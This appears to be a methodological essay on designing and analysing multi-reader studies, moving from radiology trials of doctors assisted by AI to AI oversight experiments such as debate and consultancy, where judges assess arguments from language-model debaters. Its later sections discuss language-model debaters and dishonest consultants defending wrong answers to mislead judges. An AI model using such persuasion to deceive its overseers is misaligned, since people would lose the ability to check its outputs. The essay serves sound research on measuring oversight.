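The total number of readings hardly changes between five and eight readers, so the best choice in that range depends on whether readers or cases are easier to find. But readers and cases can replace each other only up to a point. *Reader Study Designs and Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) splits the uncertainty in an AUC difference into parts due to cases, readers and combinations of the two. Only adding cases reduces the parts due to cases alone, and only adding readers reduces the part due to readers alone.

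With three readers, even an unlimited number of cases would give only about 62% power. The study would measure each reader's gain perfectly, but three readers are too few to infer how much others would gain. A study with fewer than about 75 cases could not reach 80% power with any number of readers, because they would all read the same small set, which might happen to favor one kind of scan.

These limits support Hillis and Schartz's advice to use at least four readers, though four is still very few. Two or three are enough to do the calculations, but they are less likely to be representative. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) cite this advice in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* to explain why they used 17 readers, whom they divided by experience. Each reader judged 500 mammograms with and without AI. The four senior residents gained 0.027 in AUC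 with AI, but the 95% interval ran from −0.014 to 0.068. The interval for the nine junior residents was less than half as wide.

Many radiology studies are small. Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, reviewed 51 studies and found a median of six readers, 48 patients with the disease and 38 without. Those patient medians add up to 86, about half the 170 cases needed with six readers according to estimates from the dissection study. Other studies may need fewer cases, because Cov2 − Cov3 was unusually large in the dissection study.

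A study needs fewer cases if its conclusion is narrower. With five readers, the requirement falls from 213 cases to 126 if readers are treated as fixed, meaning that the conclusion covers only those readers, and to 166 if cases are treated as fixed instead. Fixing cases saves less here because there are so few readers. With ten readers, fixing cases saves more. Chakraborty finds that detecting a difference of 0.044 then takes about 163 cases with both readers and cases random, 133 with readers fixed and 53 with cases fixed.

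The number of cases needed also depends on their mix. The 213 cases would include 84 patients with a dissection and 129 without, the same ratio as in the pilot. *Power Estimation for Multireader ROC Methods* (Hillis, Obuchowski and Berbaum, 2011) analyzed the same data with smooth ROC curves. In one of its calculations, five readers would need 330 cases at the pilot's ratio but 220 if half the patients had a dissection.

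### Five ways to share out the work

All these figures assume that every reader reads every case in both conditions. Hillis and Schartz's software also covers four other layouts. In a nested layout, each level of one factor occurs with only one level of another. For example, judges are nested within condition if each judge works in only one condition.

| Layout | Who judges what | Covariances | Oversight experiment of this shape |
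|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial | Every judge, every case, both conditions | All three remain | Everyone judges the same answers before and after reading a critique |
| Judges nested in condition | Each judge works in one condition, on all the cases | No Cov1 | Half the judges see only debates and half see only consultancies, on the same questions |
| Cases nested in condition | Every judge works in both conditions, with different cases in each | Cov1 = Cov3 = 0 | The assisted and unassisted questions are separate samples |
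| Cases nested in judge | Each judge has her own cases and judges them in both conditions | Cov2 = Cov3 = 0 | Programmers check changes to their own projects with and without critiques |
| Mixed split-plot | Each group of judges has its own cases, and the group is factorial within itself | All three remain within a group; zero between groups | Several teams of judges each receive a different batch of questions |

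The factorial layout gives the most statistical power for a given number of judges and cases, and 92% of the studies in Dendumrongsup and colleagues' review used it. Its drawback for oversight experiments is that a judge may remember a question when she sees it again.

**Judges nested in condition.** Assigning each judge to one protocol avoids that problem and keeps judges from carrying habits from one protocol into the other. Cov1 disappears because no judge has a result in both conditions. The drawback is that differences in judges' general ability no longer cancel. With the dissection estimates, this layout needs 20 readers (ten per condition), 135 cases and 2,700 readings. The factorial layout reaches the same power with eight readers, 134 cases and 2,144 readings. The nested study needs only 26% more readings, but two and a half times as many people. Recruiting them is a serious obstacle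 if the judges are specialist doctors, but less so if they are online workers.

**Cases nested in condition.** Radiologists use this layout when a patient cannot safely have both tests, for example because of the radiation dose. In oversight research, the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues resembles it. The layout can require many more cases because differences in question difficulty no longer cancel between conditions. Setting Cov1 and Cov3 to zero in the power formula gives about 470 cases per condition for five readers, or 940 in all, compared with 213 in the factorial layout. A researcher who only wants to stop judges from seeing a question twice would usually do better to swap questions between groups, so that the questions one group sees with assistance are the ones another group sees without it. This design is not one of the five layouts, and its analysis has to account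 for the swap.

When **cases are nested in judge**, no two judges share a case, so their errors are independent and both covariances between judges are zero. Eight readers would need roughly 70 cases each, about half the 134 in the factorial layout, but the study would need some 570 cases in total, and someone has to establish the right answer for each.

**Mixed split-plot.** This layout is a compromise between the factorial layout and giving each judge separate cases. Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis (2012), in *Multi-reader ROC Studies with Split-plot Designs*, compare six layouts:

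| Layout | Readers | Patients | Total readings | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial, small | 6 | 60 | 720 | 0.83 |
| Factorial, large | 6 | 120 | 1,440 | 1.16 |
| Two groups | 6 | 120 | 720 | 1.00 |
| Three groups | 9 | 120 | 720 | 1.20 |
| Four groups | 12 | 120 | 720 | 1.33 |
| Readers nested in condition | 12 | 120 | 1,440 | 0.90 |

With six readers and 720 readings in total, splitting the readers into two groups that each read a different 60 patients gives a more precise estimate than having all six read the same 60. Chen, Gong and Gallas (2018) show mathematically in *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies* that this kind of gain is general, but that it requires more cases with a verified diagnosis. Whether the split design suits an oversight experiment therefore depends on whether judging an answer costs more than having an expert check it in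 advance.

Obuchowski and colleagues also describe a layout for testing four computer aids in one study. It divides 36 readers into four groups and 200 patients into four blocks. Each group reads every block with and without an aid, using a different aid for each block. The pairing of aids and blocks differs between groups, so every aid is tried on every patient. Researchers could compare four kinds of AI critique in the same way.

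### Planning without a pilot

A researcher with no pilot data has to supply four values for the formula. Hillis and Schartz explain how to make a reasonable guess at each.

To set σ², she guesses how much the true gain varies between readers. If the middle 95% of readers have gains within a range of width *w*, then σ² = (*w* / 3.92)² / 2. For example, gains between −0.02 and 0.08 span 0.10 and give a σ² of 0.00033.

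For the error variance, she can use a formula by Obuchowski:

Var = 0.0099 × exp(−*a*² / 2) × [(5*a*² + 8) / *n*₁ + (*a*² + 8) / *n*₀]

Here *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of positive and negative cases, and *a* is √2 times the inverse normal value of the expected AUC (1.47 for an AUC of 0.85). For the dissection study, the formula gives 0.00109, 36% more than the estimate from the data, and so leads to a larger study. If the figure of merit is percent correct, the error variance for a judge with true accuracy *p* is just *p*(1 − *p*) / *K*.

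The last two values are correlations, because covariances change with the number of cases. One is the correlation between a reader's errors in the two conditions. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.59 in 20 earlier analyses, and the lower value is more cautious. The other is the difference between the correlations behind Cov2 and Cov3, which should be near zero if the two conditions are very similar.

Suppose a researcher expects an AUC of at least 0.85 and wants to detect a difference of 0.06 with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. If σ² is 0.0001, the first correlation is 0.35 and the gap is 0.05, a study with six readers needs 172 cases. With a gap of 0.13, as in the dissection study, it would need about 220. The free R package *MRMCsamplesize*, available on CRAN, does this kind of calculation for factorial studies.

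Guesses based on scanner comparisons may be very inaccurate for AI assistance. In the breast cancer trial that Obuchowski and colleagues analyze, radiologists worked with and without a computer aid, and the correlation between a reader's errors in the two conditions was 0.95. The gap was only 0.006. A study with these correlations needs far fewer cases than one with the dissection study's correlations to detect a difference of the same size. However, the aid raised the average AUC by only 0.0076, and differences that small are hard to detect even with little noise.

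### Why researchers should publish their variances

A pilot is better than a guess, but a small one can mislead. In Hillis, Obuchowski and Berbaum's analysis of the dissection data, the estimate of σ² was negative. With three readers, replacing it with zero gives a requirement of 559 cases, but replacing it with 0.0001, which still implies quite similar gains, gives 1,898. With ten readers, the same change raises the requirement only from 162 cases to 174.

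They also simulated thousands of pilots for a planned study whose true power was 78%. With three readers and 50 cases in the pilot, the middle half of the power estimates ran from 64% to 96%. With ten readers and 200 cases, it still ran from 68% to 86%. It therefore makes sense to check, before recruiting anyone, how the required numbers of readers and cases change under less favourable values. Hillis and colleagues add that the pilot should resemble the planned study in conditions, reader expertise and case selection.

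Published estimates from many studies would make planning more reliable, but Hillis and Schartz say researchers rarely report them. The 20 analyses behind the range of correlations come from one paper and all used the same 529 cases. That paper also reported values for σ², but 14 of the 20 were too large to be mathematically possible for AUCs between 0.5 and 1. Hillis and Schartz suspect that the values should have been divided by 529 but weren't.

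The same gap in reporting makes it harder to combine studies. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of AI aids for finding lung nodules, pooled studies in which the same readers read the same cases with and without AI. None of the studies reported the paired data or within-reader correlations needed to account for this overlap, so the pooled confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

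An oversight paper could avoid both problems by reporting σ², the error variance and the three covariances, along with the number of cases behind them. Publishing every judge's verdict on every case would be better still, because other researchers could recalculate these values for a different figure of merit or mix of cases.

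## Doctors reading scans with and without AI: the closest medical parallel

The aortic dissection study compared two kinds of scan, but two studies from 2026 used the same methods to compare doctors working alone with the same doctors assisted by AI. One found no significant gain, and the other found a gain in the doctors' ratings but no significant gain in their decisions.

### Cardiologists who overruled a good assistant

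Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Doctors often miss severe cases in which the pressure difference across the valve is low. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested software that checks for severe stenosis using the measurements from a heart ultrasound, but not the images. Five cardiologists from one American hospital read ultrasounds from 200 patients. A panel of outside experts judged that 100 of the patients had severe stenosis and the other 100 did not.

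In the first session, each cardiologist read 100 ultrasounds unaided, without knowing the study's purpose, then received training on the AI and read the other 100 with its help. After a four-week break, they read all 200 again with the conditions swapped. With AI, their average AUC rose from 0.865 to 0.883 in the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz analysis, a gain of 0.018 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.037, *p* = 0.064), and the share of severe cases they caught rose from 79.4% to 83.8%. Neither increase was statistically significant, but they worked 24% faster with AI.

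The AI did better alone than the cardiologists did with its help. It flagged all 100 severe cases and 18 of the others, so a cardiologist who always followed it would have classified 91% of the patients correctly and missed no severe case. None of the five followed it consistently. The AI's perfect detection rate is partly due to the study's design, because the software applies guideline limits for valve area, pressure and blood speed, and the study defined severe stenosis using the same measurements. The researchers also excluded patients whose measurements were unreliable.

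The paper repeats the analysis without the one cardiologist whose accuracy fell with AI. The gain rises to 0.028 and *p* drops to 0.005. The paper labels this analysis exploratory, and it deserves little weight, because removing whoever did worst with assistance will raise the average gain even if the assistance is useless. The paper attributes this cardiologist's result to entrenched habits and describes their unaided detection rate as low. But its averages imply that this cardiologist caught about 86% of severe cases in both conditions, while the other four averaged 78% unaided. The AI's manufacturer sponsored the study, and three of the five authors work or consult for it.

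### When ratings improve more clearly than decisions

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, had six radiologists read 258 ultrasounds, half of them showing cancer. The radiologists read all of them unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI that outlined the suspicious area and gave a likelihood of cancer. For each patient, they decided whether to recommend further tests ("recall") and rated the likelihood of cancer from −100 to 100. Because the unaided session always came first, some of the gain with AI may be due to familiarity with the task or the images.

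The researchers used the Obuchowski-Rockette method for the ratings, with readers and cases both random. AUC rose from 0.921 to 0.953 (*p* = 0.002). For the decisions, they used mixed models, a form of regression that can also treat readers and cases as samples. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.9%, but with *p* = 0.061. The changes differed greatly between radiologists:

| Reader (years of experience) | AUC | Cancers recalled | Benign cases cleared | Accuracy |
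|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (17) | +0.008 | +6.2 | −11.6 | −2.7 |
| 2 (1) | +0.024 | −2.3 | +21.0 | +9.3 |
| 3 (14) | +0.043 | +4.6 | +7.8 | +6.2 |
| 4 (38) | +0.028 | +2.4 | −3.1 | −0.4 |
| 5 (1) | +0.051 | +0.8 | +20.1 | +10.5 |
| 6 (1) | +0.034 | +0.8 | +11.6 | +6.2 |

*Changes with AI. The last three columns are in percentage points.*

Readers 1 and 4 had a higher AUC with AI but made slightly more wrong decisions. This can happen because a decision, unlike AUC, depends on the reader's cut-off. Ana, the invented code reviewer, had an AUC of 0.89 and was right about four of her six programs with a cut-off of 50. Suppose a critique leads her to rate the three programs with bugs 95, 85 and 80, and the three clean ones 70, 60 and 55. She now rates every program with a bug above every clean one, so her AUC is 1. But if she still reports a bug whenever her rating is above 50, she rejects all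 six programs and is right about only three.

Reader 1 moved in the same direction, recalling 8 more of the 129 patients with cancer and 15 more of the 129 without. Readers 2, 5 and 6, each with a year's experience, mostly became less likely to recall healthy patients.

These differences also help explain the two *p*-values. The six AUC gains are fairly consistent, averaging 0.031 with a standard deviation of 0.015, while the accuracy gains average 4.9 points with a standard deviation of 5.3. Judge-by-condition variance therefore depends on the figure of merit. A study with enough readers to detect a change in AUC may have too few to detect a change in decisions, and a *p*-value of 0.061 is weak evidence that the decisions stayed the same.

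An overseer who must accept or reject an AI's output is best judged by her decisions. It is best to report separately how many bad outputs she accepts and how many good ones she rejects, since the two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. AUC is more relevant if someone else will set the cut-off later, such as a developer who uses the ratings to rank outputs. Comparing AUC with accuracy also helps show what the judges still need. If assistance raises AUC but not accuracy, they can tell good outputs from bad and may only need advice on where to set the cut-off. If it raises neither, better cut-offs won't help much.

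The ultrasound study also shows the harm from bad advice. The AI alone misclassified 33 of the 258 cases. On these, the radiologists were right 45% of the time unaided and 36% with the AI. On the other 225, their accuracy rose from 84% to 91% with the AI. The net benefit therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. As in the heart study, the assisted doctors scored lower on average than the AI alone, which scored 87%.

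### The dispute over confidence ratings

Some researchers think radiology should rely much less on AUC. Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014), in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, examined a study in which ten radiologists looked for polyps in colon scans of 107 patients, with and without software that marks suspicious spots. The radiologists were instructed to give each possible polyp a confidence score from 1 to 100, even if they doubted it was one. But they scored only what they believed were polyps, because a normal colon has too many odd-looking spots to rate them all. The statisticians entered zero for patients without a score.

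As a result, only 15% to 47% of the patients, depending on the reader, helped determine the shape of the ROC curve. False alarms were so rare (typically two per reader in the unaided readings) that one or two scores could move the whole curve. For one radiologist, Mallett and colleagues raised the scores of two false alarms from 40 and 50 to 70 each. The AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.96, although greater confidence in a mistake should lower it. Another radiologist's unaided AUC varied with the method of calculation, from 0.74 when calculated directly from the scores to 0.92 or 0.95 with two kinds of fitted curve.

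AUC can also fall when decisions improve. With the software, three of the radiologists caught 13 to 22 percentage points more of the patients with polyps and correctly cleared 4 to 15 points fewer of those without, yet their AUCs fell. Mallett and colleagues consider this trade-off a clear improvement because patients and doctors care much more about missed polyps than about false alarms. The researchers chose these readers to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is.

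Defenders of AUC reply that if sensitivity rises and specificity falls, the software may only have made the radiologist more willing to call a scan abnormal. Mallett and colleagues answer that a microscope also changes the threshold at which people can detect abnormal cells, and nobody dismisses that as irrelevant. The comparison is not very convincing, because a microscope also helps people tell normal cells from abnormal ones, which would show up in the AUC. But Mallett and colleagues are right that a change in threshold can benefit patients. Whether it does depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, which AUC leaves out.

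Gallas, Chen and colleagues, in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, used a scoring system that avoids several of these problems. The radiologist first decides whether to recall the patient, then gives a score on a 101-point scale specific to that decision. Together, the two scales rank every patient, including those she would send home, and the ROC curve passes exactly through the point set by her recall decisions. The researchers also calculated AUC directly from the scores instead of fitting a curve. A reviewer who finds no flaw in an answer is much like a radiologist who sees no polyp, so an oversight experiment could easily use the same method. The experimenter should ask for a verdict first and then a confidence rating, whatever the verdict.

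### When half the patients are ill

Few people screened for a disease have it. In a large American trial that compared digital with film mammography, 165 of the 19,897 women with dense breasts (0.8%) had cancer. At that rate, a reader study would need about 15,600 scans to include 129 cancers. Researchers therefore enrich the case set by adding patients with the disease. Petrick and colleagues explain that this increases statistical power, and that the aim is to measure the effect of the AI aid rather than doctors' absolute performance.

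But doctors may behave differently when disease is common. Gallas and colleagues tested this with mammograms of dense breasts from the American trial. They ran five reader studies with 20 radiologists in each, and told the radiologists roughly what mix of cases to expect. Three of the studies used mostly ordinary screening cases:

| Setting | Women with cancer | Sensitivity, digital | Specificity, digital | AUC, digital | AUC, film |
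|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | 0.8% | 57% | 91% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Reader study, low | 10.6% | 68% | 61% | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Reader study, medium | 26.6% | 72% | 59% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Reader study, high | 45.6% | 75% | 53% | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Within the reader studies, AUC hardly changed as the share of cancers rose, even though the radiologists recalled more women. That stability is one of the best arguments for AUC. The radiologists' behaviour changed most between the clinic and the reader study with the fewest cancers, with specificity falling from 91% in the clinic to 61% in the study. Cancer is rarer in the clinic, but that is probably not the only reason. In the reader studies, no woman had to return for tests, and the radiologists could not see her earlier mammograms.

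What researchers tell readers about the share of cancers may also matter. Kwon and colleagues told their radiologists that about half the cases were malignant. Unaided, the radiologists caught 94% of the cancers and correctly cleared 64% of the benign cases. Goh and colleagues also used a set that was half cancers but did not tell their readers. Their junior residents caught 57% of the cancers and correctly cleared 95% of the women without cancer. One study used ultrasound and the other mammography, so the instructions may explain only part of the difference.

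A gain in an enriched study can turn into a loss in ordinary use. With AI, Reader 1 in the ultrasound study found 8 more cancers but raised 15 more false alarms. If the rates changed by the same amounts in a group of 1,000 women of whom 8 had cancer, this radiologist would find one more cancer in every two such groups and raise about 115 more false alarms in each group. Accuracy would drop by 11 percentage points, compared with 3 in the study. Even this estimate assumes that the radiologist would use the same threshold for calling a scan suspicious, which the mammography results make doubtful.

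Direct comparisons between reader studies and practice are harder to interpret. In the clinical trial, the AUC for women with dense breasts was 0.110 higher with digital mammography than with film (95% interval 0.04 to 0.18). But film did slightly better in all five reader studies. Gallas and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in statistical analysis and image processing. They did not have the trial's original processing software, and their monitors were not calibrated. The comparison therefore can't show whether reader studies in general predict clinical results. Gallas and colleagues also cite earlier work by Evans and colleagues, in which radiologists marked more cases as cancer in a set with 50% cancers than when the same cases were mixed into their normal work.

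Prospective trials, which follow patients through real care, avoid the artificial setting but often measure something different. According to Kwon and colleagues, AI-supported reading in the MASAI mammography trial was no worse than double reading, in which two radiologists check each mammogram. This result supports changing how a screening programme works, but it does not measure how much AI improves any one radiologist's judgment.

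Researchers who test oversight methods face the same choice. If only 2% of an AI's outputs contain a serious flaw, they will probably have to add flawed ones to learn anything about detection. They should report results for flawed and sound outputs separately, so others can work out the effect at a realistic rate. A smaller test at that rate would also help show whether judges become less suspicious when flaws are rare.

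### Who benefits from the AI

Five or six readers are too few to show which kinds of doctor gain from AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analyzed 140 radiologists who looked for 15 types of finding in chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists gave probabilities from 0 to 100, and their error was the distance from the reference values. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The effect of AI ranged from reducing the error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3.

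Part of that range is measurement noise, since most radiologists judged only 30 patients in each condition. The researchers reduced its influence by pulling each estimate towards the average, more strongly for less reliable estimates. After this adjustment, the half of the radiologists who gained most improved by 0.47 points on average and the other half got worse by 0.36, so the overall average was close to zero. The sizes of these two changes are more informative than the paper's extremely small *p*-value for the difference between the halves. That *p*-value means little, because dividing people by how much they gained guarantees a difference in gains.

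Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Neither did unaided skill, which had no significant relationship with the gain when Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the gain on another. Measuring both on the same patients made weaker radiologists seem to gain more because of regression to the mean. A radiologist who happens to do badly on some cases without AI will probably do better on them the second time, with or without help. The AI's accuracy was a better predictor, as radiologists gained more where its errors were smaller.

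The newer studies hint that less experienced readers gain more from AI, but their groups contain only three to nine people. In Kwon and colleagues' study, the three radiologists with one year's experience gained 6 to 11 points in accuracy, while the other three changed by −3 to +6 points. Goh and colleagues found gains of 3.1 points for junior residents, 4.3 for senior residents and 1.6 for consultants. Novices may well gain more on some tasks, but Yu and colleagues' much larger sample is a good reason not to assume it. An oversight researcher who wants to know whether weaker judges benefit most should measure their skill on separate questions.

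### What goes wrong when researchers pool the readings

Not all crossover studies account for readers and cases. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, tested an AI for finding prostate cancer on MRI scans. Sixteen radiologists each read scans from 30 patients, with and without AI, in sessions four weeks apart. No two radiologists shared a patient, so cases were nested within judges. The share of healthy patients that radiologists correctly cleared rose from 57.7% to 71.7% with AI (95% interval for the gain 6.4 to 21.4 points, *p* < 0.001).

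The crossover was sensible, but the researchers pooled the readings from all 16 radiologists and compared the two conditions with a chi-square test, which treats every reading as independent. The test ignores the fact that each radiologist read the same patients in both conditions, and using that pairing would normally make the comparison more precise. It also ignores the possibility that radiologists differ in how much they gain from AI, which makes a claim about other radiologists less certain. These two errors have opposite effects on the interval, so the published totals aren't enough to tell whether it is too wide or too narrow. The test for individual tumours also wrongly treats 349 tumours in 180 patients as independent.

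A simple and better analysis would have been to calculate each radiologist's gain and run a *t*-test on the 16 gains. Since each radiologist had different patients, the spread of these gains reflects variation in both readers and cases. If true gains varied between radiologists with a standard deviation of 13 points, as the observed gains did in the ultrasound study, the interval would run from about 3 to 25 points, before any narrowing from the pairing. The AI probably did reduce false alarms, but the size of the reduction is less certain than the paper suggests.

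Goh and colleagues used both kinds of analysis in one paper. With the Obuchowski-Rockette method, neither group of residents had a significant gain in AUC (*p* = 0.38 for juniors and 0.13 for seniors). For accuracy, they used permutation tests, which shuffle the data many times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one, and both groups improved significantly (*p* = 0.005 and 0.002). This looks like the reverse of the ultrasound result, with better decisions but no better ratings. However, the junior residents' interval for accuracy, 1.3 to 4.9 points, is almost exactly what one gets by treating their 4,500 readings in each condition as independent, and the same is true of the senior residents' interval. The difference between the accuracy and AUC results may come from the analysis rather than the doctors.

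Analysis cannot correct some design mistakes. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists read 50 X-rays without AI and then a different 50 with it. Their average score rose from 597 to 619, but the second set may have been easier, or the radiologists may have improved with practice. Recruiting another thousand radiologists would not have ruled out either explanation. Swapping the two sets for half of the radiologists would have balanced the difficulty of the X-rays, but not the effect of practice.

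## Debates about a text the judge cannot see: the debater as a third source of variation

QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them old science-fiction stories. Debate researchers have used it repeatedly because they can easily imitate an overseer who knows less than the AI by letting the debaters read the story and showing the judge little or none of it. The early results were discouraging and the later ones positive, partly because the experiments compared different things.

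### From null results to positive ones

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, with up to three short quotations in support. The 194 judges, all online workers, had 90 seconds with each story, too little time to read its roughly 5,000 words. Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. Three judges answered each question in each condition, and the published data cover 1,472 questions.

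Accuracy was between 63% and 70% with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. It was 72% to 74% with the quotations, and 68% to 72% with the quotations and arguments. The paper compares the conditions without a significance test, so it does not treat the judges or the questions as samples.

The same group then added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They tried out 32 judges and kept the best 16, who had five minutes per judgment and could abstain. When abstaining earned only a small reward, judges with quotations alone were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With arguments and rebuttals as well, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. A repeated-measures analysis of variance found no significant effect of the arguments. Its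 degrees of freedom, 1 and 12, suggest that it compared averages for 13 judges, which would treat the judges as a sample and the questions as fixed. With so few judges and no confidence interval, the result doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

In Michael and colleagues' study, judges saw only the debaters' quotations from the text, but they could question the debaters and decide when to stop. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and 74% of 96 consultancies with a person. When GPT-4 argued instead, they were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies.

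A test of two proportions comparing human debate with human consultancy gave *p* = 0.04. The gain was about 10 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 21 if every verdict is treated as independent. A design effect of only 1.07, meaning a variance 7% larger than under independence, would raise *p* above 0.05. However, overlap in judges and questions between the conditions could also make the comparison more precise.

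As a check, Michael and colleagues fitted a mixed model that treats judges as a sample and allows each judge to do better in some conditions than others. It gave *p* = 0.049. The model has no term for questions. Instead, they compared how much verdicts varied within a question with how much they varied overall, and found no clear sign that the choice of question mattered. But they held only about 1.5 human debates per question, so this comparison could easily miss a large effect. They also started running consultancies four months after the debates, when the mix of participants had changed.

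Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, each about a different story. Each judge saw each question once, in a debate or a consultancy, and either read a finished transcript or could ask questions between rounds. The researchers rotated the assignments so that every question appeared under all four protocols. Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate test on 24 other questions with no transcript, accuracy was 60%.

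Debate beat consultancy both with finished transcripts (*p* = 0.001) and with live questioning (*p* = 0.048). These *p*-values are about what you would get by treating the roughly 240 verdicts under each protocol as independent. The paper plots how accuracy varies between judges and between questions, but its *p*-values don't seem to account for either kind of variation.

The null and positive results conflict less than they appear to. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the quotations. The later experiments compared debate with an adviser who is wrong half the time, or with no information at all. Neither gave human judges quotations alone. Khan and colleagues did give quotations alone to a language model judge, which scored higher than when it also saw the arguments. Debate may therefore help mainly because each side has a reason to find the quotations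 that the other would leave out.

### A new debate for every judge

Two radiologists who read the same patient's scan see the same image, but in Khan and colleagues' study, two judges given the same question under the same protocol read different debates, because the software generated a new one each time. If one judge was right and the other wrong, the second may have been less careful or may have read a worse debate.

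The Obuchowski-Rockette (OR) model describes each judge's overall score, but the problem is easier to see in single verdicts. Let *X* be 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. As an approximation:

*X* = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + Cₖ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + (τC)ᵢₖ + D + T + ε

The first six terms are the overall mean, the condition, the judge's ability, the question's difficulty, how well the condition suits that judge, and how well it suits that question. The debater term, D, reflects the debaters' skill. It has two parts with opposite signs, because a skilled debater raises accuracy when defending the right answer and lowers it when defending the wrong one. The transcript term, T, is how much better or worse a particular debate is than those debaters' usual performance on that question. Everything else, including the judge's lapses of attention, is in ε.

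In a live experiment each transcript has only one judge, so no analysis can separate T from ε. The OR method counts both as measurement error. This does not invalidate the significance test, since one judge's transcripts are independent of another's. But a researcher who sees a large error variance can't tell whether to train the judges or improve the debaters.

This ambiguity affects one of Khan and colleagues' results. When they combined up to six judges' verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They leave open whether combining verdicts cancelled out judges' mistakes or debaters' weak performances. Their reading of the failed debates suggests that the debaters mattered a lot. In 67% of these debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, while only 25% involved an inattentive judge.

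The debater term is a more serious problem because Khan and colleagues' main experiment used only one debater, GPT-4-Turbo, which generated 16 versions of each argument and submitted the most persuasive. One debater is not enough to estimate how much debaters vary, so the conclusion covers only that model with those settings. Their earlier trials used other prompts, word limits and versions of GPT-4, and accuracy in debates with finished transcripts stayed between 86% and 92%. Accuracy was lower with two weaker models. These comparisons are rough because each trial used different questions.

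Michael and colleagues had many debaters, but each took part in many debates. If one debater is unusually good at defending wrong answers, judges will tend to make more errors in all of that person's debates, even when the judges and questions differ. Neither the OR model nor Michael and colleagues' mixed model has a covariance for this. Estimating it would require a record of who argued each side, with every debater arguing several questions against several opponents. Separating the roles of judge and debater would also help, because the same 19 people did both.

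### Freezing the transcripts

An experimenter can separate T from ε by generating the transcripts in advance and showing each one to several judges. The single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues effectively did this, since three judges read the same written arguments.

Suppose *J* judges each assess *K* questions under two protocols, with the debaters fixed. The variance of the average difference between the protocols is roughly:

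Live: V(judges) / *J* + V(questions) / *K* + 2(σ²ₜ + σ²ₑ) / (*J* × *K*)

Frozen: V(judges) / *J* + V(questions) / *K* + 2σ²ₜ / (*M* × *K*) + 2σ²ₑ / (*J* × *K*)

V(judges) and V(questions) measure how much the true difference varies between judges and between questions. σ²ₜ is the variance of T and σ²ₑ is the variance of ε. Each question has *M* transcripts under each protocol, and the judges share them equally.

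Live debates produce a new transcript for every verdict, so the variation between transcripts averages out quickly. If all the judges instead read one frozen transcript per question, they see the same good or bad debate, and adding judges doesn't reduce this variation. In the OR model, it then becomes part of the difference between Cov2 and Cov3, together with the case-by-condition variance. The standard analysis still gives a valid test if each question and its transcripts count as one case.

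An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose there are 20 judges and 50 questions, and the chance of a correct verdict varies between transcripts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The true difference between protocols has a standard deviation of 5 points between judges and 10 points between questions, and σ²ₑ is 0.10.

| Transcripts | Number needed | Standard error, 20 judges | Standard error, unlimited judges |
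|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 2,000 | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |
| One frozen per question and protocol | 100 | 4.6 points | 4.2 points |
| Four frozen per question and protocol | 400 | 3.0 points | 2.4 points |

Freezing a single transcript nearly doubles the standard error for the same number of verdicts. That may be acceptable if the debaters are people, whose time is expensive, but there is little reason to settle for 100 transcripts when a language model can produce 400 cheaply.

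A single frozen transcript per question is also not enough to estimate σ²ₜ, because an analyst can't tell a question that suits debate from one that happened to get a good debate. Estimating σ²ₜ requires at least two transcripts per question, each read by several judges. If *n* judges read each transcript, the average scores of transcripts on the same question have a variance of σ²ₜ + σ²ₑ / *n*. For example, if that variance is 0.06 with five judges per transcript, and σ²ₑ is 0.10, then σ²ₜ is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04.

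Freezing also changes what the experiment measures, because the judge can no longer ask questions. This made no difference to accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates, but it probably matters more in consultancy, where no opponent will reveal what a dishonest consultant leaves out. In 74% of the consultancies that their judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from the consultant. In their finished consultancy transcripts, a language model had asked the questions for the judge. A frozen comparison may therefore exaggerate the advantage of debate, because asking questions is the judge's main defence in consultancy.

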